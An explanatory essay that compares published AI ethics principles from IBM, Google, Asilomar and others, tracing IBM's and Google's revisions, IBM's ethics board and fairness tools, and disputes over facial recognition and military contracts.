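# AI ethics principles from IBM, Google, Asilomar, the Partnership on AI, AI4People, the World Economic Forum and IEEE compared

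## Why these seven sets were written and how to compare them

AI ethics principles are published lists of general commitments or recommendations on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Many organisations issued such a list, or principle set, between 2016 and 2019. Seven of the best known came from IBM; Google; a conference of AI researchers at Asilomar, in California; the Partnership on AI, a coalition that five technology companies set up; AI4People, a European committee of experts; the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders; and the IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers. They range from IBM's first list, which has three items and fits on a page, through the 23 items of the Asilomar list, to the IEEE's first draft, which ran to 136 pages. They cover much the same concerns, though: whether anyone can say why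 a system reached a decision, whether it treats some groups worse than others, what happens to the data, and who is responsible when things go wrong.

Ethical principles for robotics and AI predate these seven sets. *An Updated Round Up of Ethical Principles of Robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019) starts with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and includes five principles for robots that a British research council drafted in 2010. The question is why so many organisations wrote their own sets within about three years.

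Clarke (2019), in *Principles for AI*, argues that vendors' ambitious claims for AI alarmed the public, and that companies and government bodies that wanted to use the technology began to fear regulation, so they published principles to "calm the public's nerves". This is a critic's account, but it fits IBM fairly well. Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, presented the company's first list to staff on the same day as an interview at Davos, and Zillman (2017), in *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*, reported that Rometty used the Davos appearances to ease fears about jobs. IBM was open about the motive in *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, the statement that contained the list, writing that "it is vital that people have confidence" in these systems if they are to fulfil their potential. AI4People's committee had a related fear. Floridi,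 Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, warned that society might underuse AI after a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

At Google, the pressure came from employees. According to Digital Trends, more than 4,000 of them had signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to assess drone video, before Google announced its principles. Clarke's explanation hardly fits Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) recounts that the organisers wanted to find "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist".Calling advanced AI something that "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth" is not obviously an attempt to calm people.

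### How a principle set differs from a law, a contract and a technical standard

In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected item-by-item documents that their issuers announced as statements of values about developing and using AI. They left out technical standards. Their definition describes the genre well and also shows what it lacks, since the documents, in Clarke's words, "impose no actual obligations on any organisation".

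A law binds people whether or not they endorse it. Wiley Connect's *Can AI Explain Itself?* points out that some American laws already require explanations for credit decisions, so a lender covered by them owes a refused applicant an explanation whether or not it has published a commitment to give one. Floridi and colleagues treat principles as an addition to the law, not a replacement for it. They call legal compliance "merely necessary" and compare going beyond it to playing a game well rather than just playing by the rules.

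A published principle can be written into a contract, which binds the parties who agreed to it. In its second list, from 2018, IBM promised not to use a client's data without the client's agreement, and to keep to the purposes "clearly described in the agreement". A client who thinks IBM has broken that promise can point to the signed agreement. A person whose records the client holds has no such agreement with IBM and must rely on the published promise and whatever the general law provides.

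A technical standard is a published specification, agreed through a formal process, against which someone can check a product or procedure. Wi-Fi, formally IEEE 802.11, is a familiar example. A laptop and a router from different makers can connect because both makers built to the same specification, and a laboratory can test whether they did. Nobody can run that kind of test on Google's 2018 promise of "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", because Google did not define "appropriate" or "relevant". Google still called its principles "concrete standards". The standards association behind Wi-Fi also launched the IEEE's work on AI ethics, as Winfield (2016), in *Ethically Aligned Design*, noted on joining that work. The IEEE planned from the start for this work to lead to formal standards. In IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), the committees said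 they expected some of their content to go into such standards, and the IEEE had by then approved three standards projects, including one on transparency and one on data privacy.

### When each text appeared, and who wrote it for whom

| First published | Text | Writers | Intended readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 | Tenets of the Partnership on AI | Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft | The coalition's own members |
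| 13 December 2016 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, Version 1 | IEEE committees of over 100 experts | Anyone who researches, designs, makes or promotes AI |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Conference participants, with the Future of Life Institute | AI researchers |
| 17 January 2017 | Principles for the Cognitive Era | IBM | Staff and clients |
| 12 March 2018 | *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning* | The World Economic Forum's council on human rights | Developers and businesses that use AI |
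| May 2018 | Principles for Trust and Transparency | IBM | Clients, and other technology companies |
| 7 June 2018 | *AI at Google: our principles* | Google | Its own staff, with the public looking on |
| 26 November 2018 | *AI4People* | A 12-member scientific committee and its rapporteur | Policy makers and others who could act on it |
| 25 March 2019 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition | The IEEE's AI ethics initiative | Policy makers, technologists and educators |

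Some of these dates need explanation. Suleyman (2016) announced the coalition on 28 September in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, and McGill University's notice of 3 October, *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016), mentions eight tenets already on the coalition's website. Clarke dates the tenets to April 2018, probably because Clarke consulted them then. The date of May 2018 for IBM's second list comes from an IBM executive, Miranda (2019), in *Trust and Responsibility. Earned and Practiced Daily*. The World Economic Forum's site dates *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning* (2018) to 12 March, while its press office announced the paper as new on 13 March.

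The titles are more misleading than the dates. The IEEE's "Version 1" and its "First Edition" are different documents, published more than two years apart, with a Version 2 in between. CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019), a notice from a Cambridge research centre whose staff contributed, reports that the two drafts drew 500 pages of comments. IBM's lists are even easier to confuse. In September 2018 IBM issued another list, five points for designers and developers, which Winfield enters under IBM's name. Zeng and colleagues instead use the lists of January 2017 and May 2018. Two comparisons can therefore both discuss "IBM's principles" without sharing a document. IBM has also revised the page that carries the May 2018 title, which now mentions a newer product line, watsonx, and Google has rewritten its list too, so a claim about either company's principles should give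 the date of the version it describes.

Who wrote each set matters because organizations make different promises to different readers. IBM's 2018 list covers the ownership of clients' data at length, as one would expect from a company whose business depends on storing it. Google wrote its list "to guide our work", and much of it concerns which projects the company will take on. At Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute surveyed participants beforehand, had small groups debate the wording, and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. This is strong evidence that the participants agreed, but not that anyone else did. The Partnership on AI began as a group of companies. Fortune (2016) reported that each of the five founders would have a representative on its ten-member board and that it did not intend to lobby governments. By 2018, Floridi and colleagues could describe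 it as a multi-stakeholder body, with academics and civil society groups alongside the companies.

The IEEE is hard to classify. Zeng and colleagues group it with academia and non-profits, while the Rathenau Instituut's *Overview of ethics codes and principles for AI* classifies it as industry. Both classifications have some merit, since people from universities, governments and companies wrote the first draft.

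The seven issuers are also less separate than they look in a table. Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM, was a founding member of the Partnership, signed the Asilomar list and sat on AI4People's committee. Atomium-EISMD, the body that started AI4People, lists Google and Microsoft among its founding members. AI4People's committee drew its principles from six earlier sets, including the Asilomar list, the IEEE's second draft and the Partnership's tenets, so its agreement with those three should not be counted as a fourth independent opinion.

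### The basic terms

Suppose that a bank uses software to decide on loans, and the software turns someone down.

*Explainability* is the degree to which people can learn, in terms they understand, why an AI system gave a particular output. A bank that uses software to score credit applications provides it if a clerk can tell an applicant that the bank refused them because of two missed payments last year. *Transparency* is openness about the system as a whole, and a bank can provide either one without the other. The bank is transparent if it tells all its customers that software scores their applications, what the score is for, what data trained the software and how the bank tested it.

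Writers on AI do not keep "transparency" and "explainability" distinct. Asilomar's "Failure Transparency" principle requires that people can find out why a system caused harm, which is explainability. In a draft on AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) separated explainability (whether people can easily understand how the model operates) from interpretability (whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision). AI4People prefers "explicability", which combines intelligibility with accountability. Because a shared word is poor evidence of a shared commitment, a comparison has to be based on what the writers ask for.

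*Unfair bias* is systematic, unjustifiable disadvantage to a group of people, whether it comes from a system's data, its design or the way people use it. The World Economic Forum (2018) gave the example of a lending system trained mostly on records from cities, which may wrongly exclude rural applicants because they leave fewer digital traces. A bank that lends less to people who have not repaid earlier loans also puts them at a disadvantage, but most people would accept its reason, so this would not count as unfair bias.

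*Data handling* covers the rules on who owns data, who may use it and for what purpose, and what notice, consent and protection are required. For example, these rules determine whether the bank may later use the statements the applicant sent in to market insurance.

*Accountability* means that an identifiable person or body must answer to someone else for a system's effects. A bank is accountable if its head of lending has to justify loan refusals to a financial regulator. A sentence in its annual report saying that it takes responsibility for its algorithms would not make it accountable, because the bank would not have to answer to anyone. *Redress* is a way for the affected person to contest a decision and have the harm put right. For example, a rejected applicant asks for a human review, the reviewer finds that the missed payments belonged to someone with the same name, and the bank makes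 the loan. Accountability does not guarantee redress, since a regulator could fine the bank heavily without the applicant ever getting any money.

*Trust* is an attitude that people hold, while *trustworthiness* is whether the trusted party deserves it. Customers may trust a crooked bank for years or distrust an honest one because of a news story. IBM's 2018 list quotes Rometty on the attitude: "society will decide which companies it trusts". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) covers trustworthiness, listing characteristics of the systems themselves, such as reliability, security and the management of harmful bias. The IEEE's first draft refers to "a correct level of trust", which involves both ideas, because people can trust a machine more or less than it deserves, and more trust is good only when the system deserves it.

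### Four questions and four grades

Four questions cover most of what the seven sets address: whether people can learn why a system did what it did, what the issuer does about unfair bias, who controls the data, and who is accountable for the results. Transparency falls under the first question and redress under the last.

The answers differ in strength as well as content, and they fall into four grades. An issuer can say nothing about a question. It can name a value, by saying that the value matters or that it will aim for it. It can promise a practice that its staff will carry out. Or it can set a requirement that an outsider can check.

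The statements on bias show how the grades differ. IBM's list of January 2017 mentions neither bias nor fairness, so it is silent on the subject. Google wrote in June 2018 that it would "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", and listed characteristics such as race, gender and income that call for particular care. This names the value in some detail but commits nobody to a particular task. IBM had gone further a month earlier, when it wrote that "we therefore continually test our systems". Testing is a practice, though IBM did not say how often it tests, against what measure, or who sees the results. A checkable requirement would specify such details, so that an outsider such as a journalist could find out whether it had been met. For example, a lender might undertake to publish, every year, its approval rates for rural and urban applicants with similar incomes and repayment records, and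 to bring in an outside auditor if the gap passed a stated figure.

The grades describe written commitments. A company may test its systems every day and publish nothing about it, and Zeng and colleagues caution that a gap in a list may reflect a choice of emphasis rather than a lack of concern. The grading has to be done by reading because keyword searches can mislead. Zeng and colleagues used them to measure which topics each list covered, and found that "race" refers to an arms race in the Asilomar principles but to discrimination in a trade union's list. Clarke advises readers to watch the effect of qualifiers. Terms such as "appropriate" or "where feasible" can greatly weaken a promise.

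One objection to the top grade is that it is too demanding for a general document. NIST's 2021 draft says that values such as fairness and accountability "cannot be measured consistently across domains" because they depend on context. What counts as fair in lending may not count as fair in medicine. If so, a short list meant for every use of AI will tend to score low even if its writers are sincere, so a low grade is weak evidence of bad faith. But an issuer can give outsiders something to check without a universal measure of fairness, by promising to publish the test it chose for each product and the result.

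## IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency

IBM's January 2017 list had three headings: purpose, transparency and skills. Under "purpose", IBM (2017) wrote that it developed AI "to augment human intelligence". It also predicted that such systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", a claim absent from its later lists. Under "transparency", the company promised to make clear when and why it was using AI, where the main training data came from and how it trained its systems. It also recognised under this heading that clients own their business models and intellectual property. Under "skills", IBM promised to help students and workers learn to work with the new systems.

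The May 2018 list reuses much of this wording but arranges it differently. IBM moved skills under the first principle, next to policy positions such as its opposition to taxing automation, and made the bullet point about clients a separate principle. It also added material on bias and explanations.

### The three principles of 2018

The first principle is that "the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence", not to replace it. IBM's later *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI* says that people stay responsible for decisions that an AI system supports, and that they should know when they are dealing with a machine. The principle is also commercially convenient for IBM, because a client that makes the decision will usually have to answer for it. In a disclaimer for the models on its watsonx platform, IBM describes their output as something "to augment, not replace,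 human decision-making by the Client", and tells users to review and validate it.

The second principle is that data and insights belong to their creators. Clients own the data they store with IBM and the insights that IBM's AI draws from it, and they do not have to give up rights in either to use IBM's services. IBM states that it has not given client data to any government agency under a bulk surveillance programme, and that it expects a government that wants a business client's data to ask the client directly. If the data is outside that government's jurisdiction, IBM will release it only through recognised legal channels, such as the treaties under which states assist each other's investigations. It promises to take "appropriate steps" to challenge requests that break local law, and to challenge gag orders that would stop it from telling the client. It also says it puts no backdoors in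 its products for government agencies.

These statements are unusually definite for AI principles, and a single leaked document could prove some of them false. A later version of the page, which mentions watsonx, no longer includes any promise about backdoors or encryption keys. In its place, the page repeats two bullet points about client agreements and security, so the omission may be an editing mistake rather than a change of policy.

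The third principle is that new technology must be transparent and explainable. All AI must be transparent if the public is to trust it, but only AI that helps to make "important decisions" must be explainable, and IBM does not define "important". IBM wants technology companies to be clear about who trains their systems, on what data, and "what went into their algorithm's recommendations". It promises to disclose the "major sources" of its own training data, which leaves open how much detail a client would get.

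IBM promises less about explanations than the heading suggests. It commits to "firm support" for policies that would ensure people understand how a system reached a conclusion. This does not commit IBM to giving anyone an explanation, so a refused loan applicant could not use it to demand one.

IBM is more candid about bias, writing that it "can never be fully eliminated" but that companies still have "an obligation to address it proactively". IBM says it therefore tests its systems and looks for new datasets. The admission is surely right, but it makes IBM's promise hard to break, because any bias an outsider finds is compatible with that promise.

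### Clients and the people in their data

When a hospital keeps its patients' records on IBM's cloud, IBM's promises about data go to the hospital, not to the patients.

The contracts divide responsibility along the same line. IBM's *Client Relationship Agreement for G-Cloud 15* (2025), its terms for selling cloud services to British public bodies, provides that using the services does not affect the client's ownership of its content. IBM may use that content "solely for the purpose of providing" and managing the services. Before entering anyone's personal information, the client must make the disclosures and obtain the consent that the law requires. A patient who never agreed would therefore have to complain to the hospital first. This arrangement is fairly ordinary, and European data protection law also puts most duties on the organisation that decides why to process the data.

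### The 2026 rewrite

Between January and July 2026, IBM published a new text, "IBM's Approach to Responsible Technology". IBM gives no date or reason for the change on the page, and does not say there that the 2018 principles no longer apply. An archived copy of the 2018 principles dates from 5 July and one of the new text from 31 July, so the two may have been online together for a while.

| Subject | May 2018 | 2026 |
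| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | AI is to "augment human intelligence" | Technology is to "augment human capabilities" |
| Client data | Clients own their data and insights | "Responsible collection, sharing, and use of data"; no owner named |
| Training data | IBM "will make clear" the major sources | Information about development "should be available to relevant stakeholders" |
| Explanations | AI "must be explainable" if it helps make important decisions | Systems "should be designed and developed to provide explanations" |
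| Bias | "We therefore continually test our systems" | Systems "should operate fairly within their intended context" |
| Government requests | Detailed promises, including legal challenges | Nothing |

The biggest change between IBM's 2018 and 2026 texts is in how the commitments are worded. In 2018 IBM wrote about what "we" do and what "IBM will make clear". Nearly every commitment in the 2026 text is about what a system or a technology "should" do or be, so it is no longer obvious who has to act. On bias, IBM promised a practice in 2018 and now names a value instead. Explainability no longer appears in the headings. The third principle is now that technology should be "open and transparent", and explanations come under "transparency", one of four pillars below the principles. As recently as November 2024, IBM listed five pillars, including a separate one for explainability.

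Some changes strengthen the text by widening its coverage. The privacy pillar refers to "consumers' privacy and data rights", which covers people whom the 2018 promise on client data left out. IBM has also added points that few people worried about in 2018, such as hateful output, copyright and the unpredictable behaviour of other AI systems. One plausible reason for the vaguer wording is that the principles now have to cover more. They refer to "technology" where the old ones referred to AI, and the board that oversees them also deals with quantum computing. A rule about who owns the insights from an AI system is hard to apply to a quantum computer. This would explain why IBM added a general principle, but it is less clear why it would have to drop the specific one.

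Clients may not have lost much in practice, because a new web page does not alter a signed contract. In the G-Cloud agreement of December 2025, shortly before the rewrite, the ownership promise was a legal term and not only a principle. That agreement is not evidence of what IBM has offered new clients since.

The contract is also narrower than the 2018 principle because its ownership clause covers only the content that a client supplies, whereas IBM had promised clients the "insights" as well. For AI models, IBM's product documentation fills some of this gap. *Security and privacy for foundation models* states that IBM claims no ownership of model outputs and does not train its own models on outputs or on content that clients upload. The feedback button in watsonx seems to be an exception. In a March 2026 post on the IBM Ideas Portal, *Potential Disclosure of Confidential Customer Data by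 Feedback option*, a user reported that a customer's lawyers were worried about the button. According to the post, the button's terms allow IBM to train models on whatever a user voluntarily submits. The portal marks the request as "delivered" but does not specify what IBM changed.

### The ethics board and how it reviews a project

An internal ethics board has supported the principles since 2019. The World Economic Forum's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (2021) traces the board to Francesca Rossi, who joined IBM in 2015 to work on AI ethics and brought together 40 colleagues. The group published a paper that committed the company to creating the board, among other things. Rossi and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, became its co-chairs. Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported that Montgomery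 left for General Motors in May 2025. Betsy Greytok now co-chairs the board with Rossi. IBM has since renamed the AI Ethics Board the Responsible Technology Board.

IBM (2024) described the review process in a report for the board's fifth anniversary. Each business unit has "focal points", employees whose official duties include spotting ethical problems. If a unit wants to build software that ranks job applicants for a client, for example, the focal point asks what kind of data went into the system, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for harm, such as choosing which employees to dismiss. The focal point can deal with the risks directly or refer the project to the board. The review produces "guardrails", or conditions, for that use. The board's remit includes systems that IBM builds for clients, according to IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust*, and a committee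 of its most senior leaders oversees the board.

This is a real procedure, and more than many companies have described in public, but it is entirely internal. The board members quoted in IBM's anniversary report all work for IBM, and the report contains no count of the projects the board has reviewed, changed or refused. Under the definition of accountability used here, business units are accountable to the board and the board to senior management, but nobody outside the company can use this process to hold the business units or the board to account.

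IBM also offers tools for checking AI systems. One is AI Fairness 360, a free software library that IBM released in 2018 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. The World Economic Forum counted 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias in it. One common metric divides one group's approval rate by another's, so a result of 1 means equal rates. For example, if a lender approves 15 of 50 rural applicants and 25 of 50 urban ones, the result is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6.

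One of the algorithms, reweighing, then changes how much each record counts when the lender trains a new model. The lender approved 40 of the 100 applicants, so if location made no difference, 20 of those approved would be rural. Only 15 are, so each approved rural applicant counts as about 1.33 (20/15) and each approved urban applicant counts as 0.8 (20/25). With the refusals weighted in the same way, both groups have an approval rate of 40% in the training data.

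The lender has to choose which of the library's 70 metrics to use, and the metrics can conflict. A model can approve rural and urban applicants at equal rates and still do badly on a metric that compares how often it refuses applicants from each group who would have repaid. So a company can truthfully say it has tested for bias with AI Fairness 360 without having decided what it means by fairness.

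IBM sells watsonx.governance to companies that want to keep track of their AI systems. The product includes a questionnaire, based on IBM's Risk Atlas, a catalogue of more than 60 risks, that produces a risk profile for a planned use. IBM runs its own governance programme partly on watsonx and describes the programme as a "living lab" for what it sells. Selling governance tools gives IBM a commercial reason to take governance seriously and to present its own record as a success.

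### The World Economic Forum's case study

The most detailed outside account of these arrangements is the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), a white paper written with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. The account is favourable to IBM, which is one of the Forum's partners, and presents "IBM's ethics journey" as something other organisations might follow. Eight months earlier, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had become co-chair of a Forum alliance on AI. IBM would share its approach to AI ethics and its consulting expertise through that alliance, according to the press material for the launch, the World Economic Forum's *Supplemental Information* (2021).

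The Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab nevertheless recommended the study as "independent" in *Recommended Reading*. Ganapini (2021) was more careful in a summary also titled *Responsible Use of Technology*, disclosing a current collaboration with Rossi's team. The summary praised IBM's lead and concluded that companies can be fully trustworthy only alongside independent oversight, clear laws and an informed public.

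The study is good evidence of what IBM had set up by 2021, but weak evidence that any of it worked. In their article about the study, its co-authors wrote only that "over time, there might be ways to measure" the successes and failures of such efforts. They conceded that a central board could not oversee IBM's more than 345,000 employees, which is why the company relies on focal points and a volunteer "advocacy network".

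### Faces, photographs and consent

IBM released a dataset called Diversity in Faces in January 2019, eight months after it published the principles, to make face analysis work well for more kinds of people. According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it consisted of about one million Flickr photographs, which IBM labelled mostly automatically under ten coding schemes. IBM's own paper, *Diversity in Faces* (2019), lists measures such as skin colour, predicted age and gender, pose, and facial symmetry. Three of the schemes used distances, areas and ratios that IBM computed from 19 landmarks on each face.

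In March 2019 NBC News reported that neither the photographers nor the people in the photographs had known about this use. The photographers had posted the pictures under licences that allowed reuse, but few of them probably expected IBM to measure the faces in them. IBM replied that it took privacy seriously, that the pictures were publicly available, that only verified researchers could get the dataset, and that people could opt out. Opting out was difficult because IBM had not published a list of the photographs. In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM under a state law that requires written consent for collecting biometric data such as face measurements.

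IBM was in a sense carrying out its 2018 principles, although its use of the photographs can look like a breach of them. It had promised to "find new data sets" to deal with bias, and a more varied set of faces was one. The principle on data did not rule this out, because the people in the photographs were not clients. The photographers were "creators" in the ordinary sense, but none of the promises under that principle applied to them.

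In June 2020 Krishna wrote to members of the US Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He also opposed using such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or any purpose at odds with IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency. Ganapini cites IBM's willingness to rethink its facial recognition software as a sign that the company was building its values into its products. Dropping a product line is stronger evidence of this than publishing a statement, though it is unclear how much business IBM gave up.

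In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that IBM had a contract worth about £54.7 million with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics platform, which would include facial matching for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that it was keeping to its 2020 commitment. It said the platform compared suspects with a database of fingerprints and photographs and could not take in the video normally needed to pick out faces in a crowd. That answer is consistent with Krishna's letter, which referred to "general-purpose" facial recognition, but many readers in 2020 had probably understood him to mean that IBM was leaving facial recognition altogether.

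### The 2026 dispute over bias

In an April 2026 shareholder proposal, the proposers asked IBM to report on how it eliminates bias from its AI models and to assess the risk that avoiding "disparate impact", meaning unequal effects on different groups, would make outputs less accurate. In their supporting statement, which the investor network PRI reproduces, they acknowledged AI Fairness 360 but warned of harm from "correcting accurate output" for the sake of equity.

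IBM's board of directors opposed the proposal in a response quoted in CIO.com's *IBM shareholder proposal demands IBM defend AI bias protocols* (2026). The directors argued that IBM already published most of the information in technical reports, model documentation and submissions to a Stanford transparency index, and that another report would divert management's attention. They added that IBM makes small models for businesses, which clients adapt, and gives clients tools to "address bias issues that may arise". This leaves much of the work of addressing bias to clients, though the directors did not go as far as calling bias the clients' problem.

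Most of the analysts CIO.com interviewed thought IBM's answer was accurate, and several said the company discloses more than its competitors. Their objections were about responsibility. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group said the industry habitually leaves customers to remove bias, and "accountability is the victim". Noah Kenney, a consultant, argued that most bias enters through the training data, before customers use the model, and that later corrections have diminishing returns. If Kenney is right, clients can do only part of what IBM's answer leaves to them, and the "obligation to address it proactively" that IBM accepted in 2018 falls mainly on whoever trains the model.

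The proposal got 2.4% of the votes, according to a copy of IBM's filing at Boardroom Alpha. The result is weak evidence that shareholders approve of how IBM handles bias, because those who wanted IBM to do more about unequal effects also had good reason to vote against the proposal.

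## Google's AI Principles

Google published its first AI principles on 7 June 2018, during a dispute with its employees about a military contract. In February 2025 it replaced them with a version that no longer rules out weapons or surveillance, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply AI for classified work at the Pentagon.

### Project Maven and the text of June 2018

The contract was for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the programme's footage analysis as part of the process for finding targets. The employees' petition against it gathered more than 4,600 signatures by TechSpot's count, and at least 13 employees resigned. Fortune (2018) reported that tech workers had started a wider petition aimed at Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Researchers also warned in an open letter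 of a "dangerous alliance" between one country's military and companies that hold personal data from all over the world.

*Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported at the time that Google had given way on Maven a week before it published its principles, saying it would not renew the contract. The principles therefore did not end Google's part in Maven, but employees now knew what to expect the next time such a contract came up.

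Google wrote that it would assess AI applications against seven objectives: social benefit, avoiding unfair bias, safety, accountability to people, privacy, scientific excellence, and limiting harmful uses. It said it would try to avoid unjust effects on people, but added that telling fair from unfair biases "is not always simple" and varies between cultures. On accountability, it promised to design systems "that provide appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal" and are subject to "appropriate human direction and control". On privacy, it said it would "give opportunity for notice and consent" and offer "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data".

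The promise of appeal demands the most of Google. If Google's software wrongly removes a small shop from its maps, an explanation tells the owner why, but an appeal requires someone at Google who can put the shop back. IBM had promised nothing similar a month earlier. Still, Google left "appropriate" and "relevant" undefined, so a breach would have been hard to show.

The list of "AI applications we will not pursue" was firmer. Google said it would not design or deploy AI in four areas:

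- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything with a purpose that conflicts with human rights or with generally recognised rules of international law

The ban on harmful technologies was not really a ban, because Google said it would go ahead with a risky project if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The ban on weapons had no such exception, and it was nearly something an outsider could check, since a journalist who found Google building a missile guidance system would have proved a breach.

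The ban might not have covered Maven. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is not a weapon, and the Pentagon could say that the software's principal purpose is to gather intelligence. Google said in the same text that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The list still seems to have cost Google some business. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026) credits the 2018 principles with leading the company to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and resigned over the 2026 Pentagon deal. The essay is therefore a committed opponent's account, but it is also the most detailed inside account of that deal.

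A later copy of the list, Google's *AI Principles*, has the same objectives and exclusions but ends with a new sentence: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

### What Google changed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions in its 2018 *AI Principles* with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the two versions.

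| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Proceed where benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Bias | "Seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", with a list of sensitive characteristics | Design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to "avoid unfair bias" |
| Explanation and appeal | "Relevant explanations, and appeal" | Nothing |
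| Feedback | "Appropriate opportunities for feedback" | "Feedback mechanisms" |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Privacy | Privacy safeguards, with "opportunity for notice and consent" | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence to align with them |
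| Weapons | Excluded | Nothing |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates international norms | Nothing |
| Intellectual property | Nothing | "Respecting intellectual property rights" |

The changes to Google's other promises matter more to most users than the removal of the exclusions, which got most of the attention. Google has dropped its vague promise to explain results and let people contest them. It has also replaced notice and consent, which a company either provides or does not, with the much looser aim of promoting privacy.

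Google has arguably become a little more specific about bias. In 2018 it said only that it would "seek to avoid" unjust effects, but it now mentions the practices of testing and monitoring. It does not say what it tests for or who sees the results, and it has dropped the list of characteristics, such as race and income, that showed which groups it had in mind.

The change from "direction and control" to "oversight" may be only stylistic. Read strictly, though, "oversight" is a weaker commitment, because someone can oversee a system without being able to direct it.

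International law has a smaller role in Google's current principles than in the 2018 version, where it was a reason to refuse a project. It is now one of several things that Google's oversight should "align with", along with "user goals" and "social responsibility", and Google does not say what happens when these conflict.

### Google's reasons and its critics' case

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in a blog post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In the post, Google's *Responsible AI*, they wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had also published frameworks that companies could follow. They described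 a "global competition" for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They also argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

Hassabis expanded on this in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that many companies now offered capable models and that "a lot of that is commoditized now". He also said Google could help defend against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, but noted that some countries were building them anyway.

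Because AI is widely available, a refusal by Google would probably not keep it out of armies, but that does not show that Google should supply them. Geopolitics also does not explain why Google stopped promising explanations, appeals, notice and consent, and the post gives no other reason. Perhaps Google thought these promises no longer suited a company whose models run inside other companies' products. If a bank builds a loan system on a Google model, for example, the bank has to hear the rejected applicant's appeal. But Google also runs its own products for billions of people, and the promises would still make sense there.

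Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both condemned the removal of the exclusions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In April 2025 an interviewer asked Hassabis about DeepMind's early promise to keep its technology away from the military. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* records his reply that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that this is not a principle, because people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

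Hassabis was right that Google had always weighed benefits against risks, since the 2018 text mentions this twice. But the ban on weapons applied regardless of the benefits, and Google removed it, so the principles had changed. Hassabis had made a more defensible claim to Axios two months earlier, that "our values and our intent" were the same, though outsiders have no way to check this.

A biography of Hassabis that Turner quotes offers a better argument for Google's position. Hassabis once tried to negotiate binding safeguards for DeepMind, and concluded that it was "not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance" because people would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. The 2018 exclusions support this to some extent. Google wrote them with special-purpose systems in mind, and "principal purpose" is hard to apply to a chatbot that can summarise a novel or a list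 of targets. Still, if the lines were in the wrong places, Google could have redrawn them, and it did not.

### How Google applies the principles

In 2018 Google called its AI principles "concrete standards" that would "actively govern" its work. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026) call them "north star standards" for research, products and business decisions. They are introducing Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published that February, which describes how a model gets from the laboratory to the public.

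Google first tests a new model against its safety policies, which cover areas such as child safety and dangerous content. This includes red teaming, in which specialists pose as malicious users and try to make the model misbehave in ways that routine tests would miss. One team ran more than 350 such exercises in 2025. Google then tries to fix the problems it finds by training the model further or adding filters around it. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind decides whether to release the model, and separate reviews cover the products built on it. Google also publishes a model card, which describes how Google made the model, what the model does and what it is for. After the launch, Google monitors how people use the model and collects their feedback.

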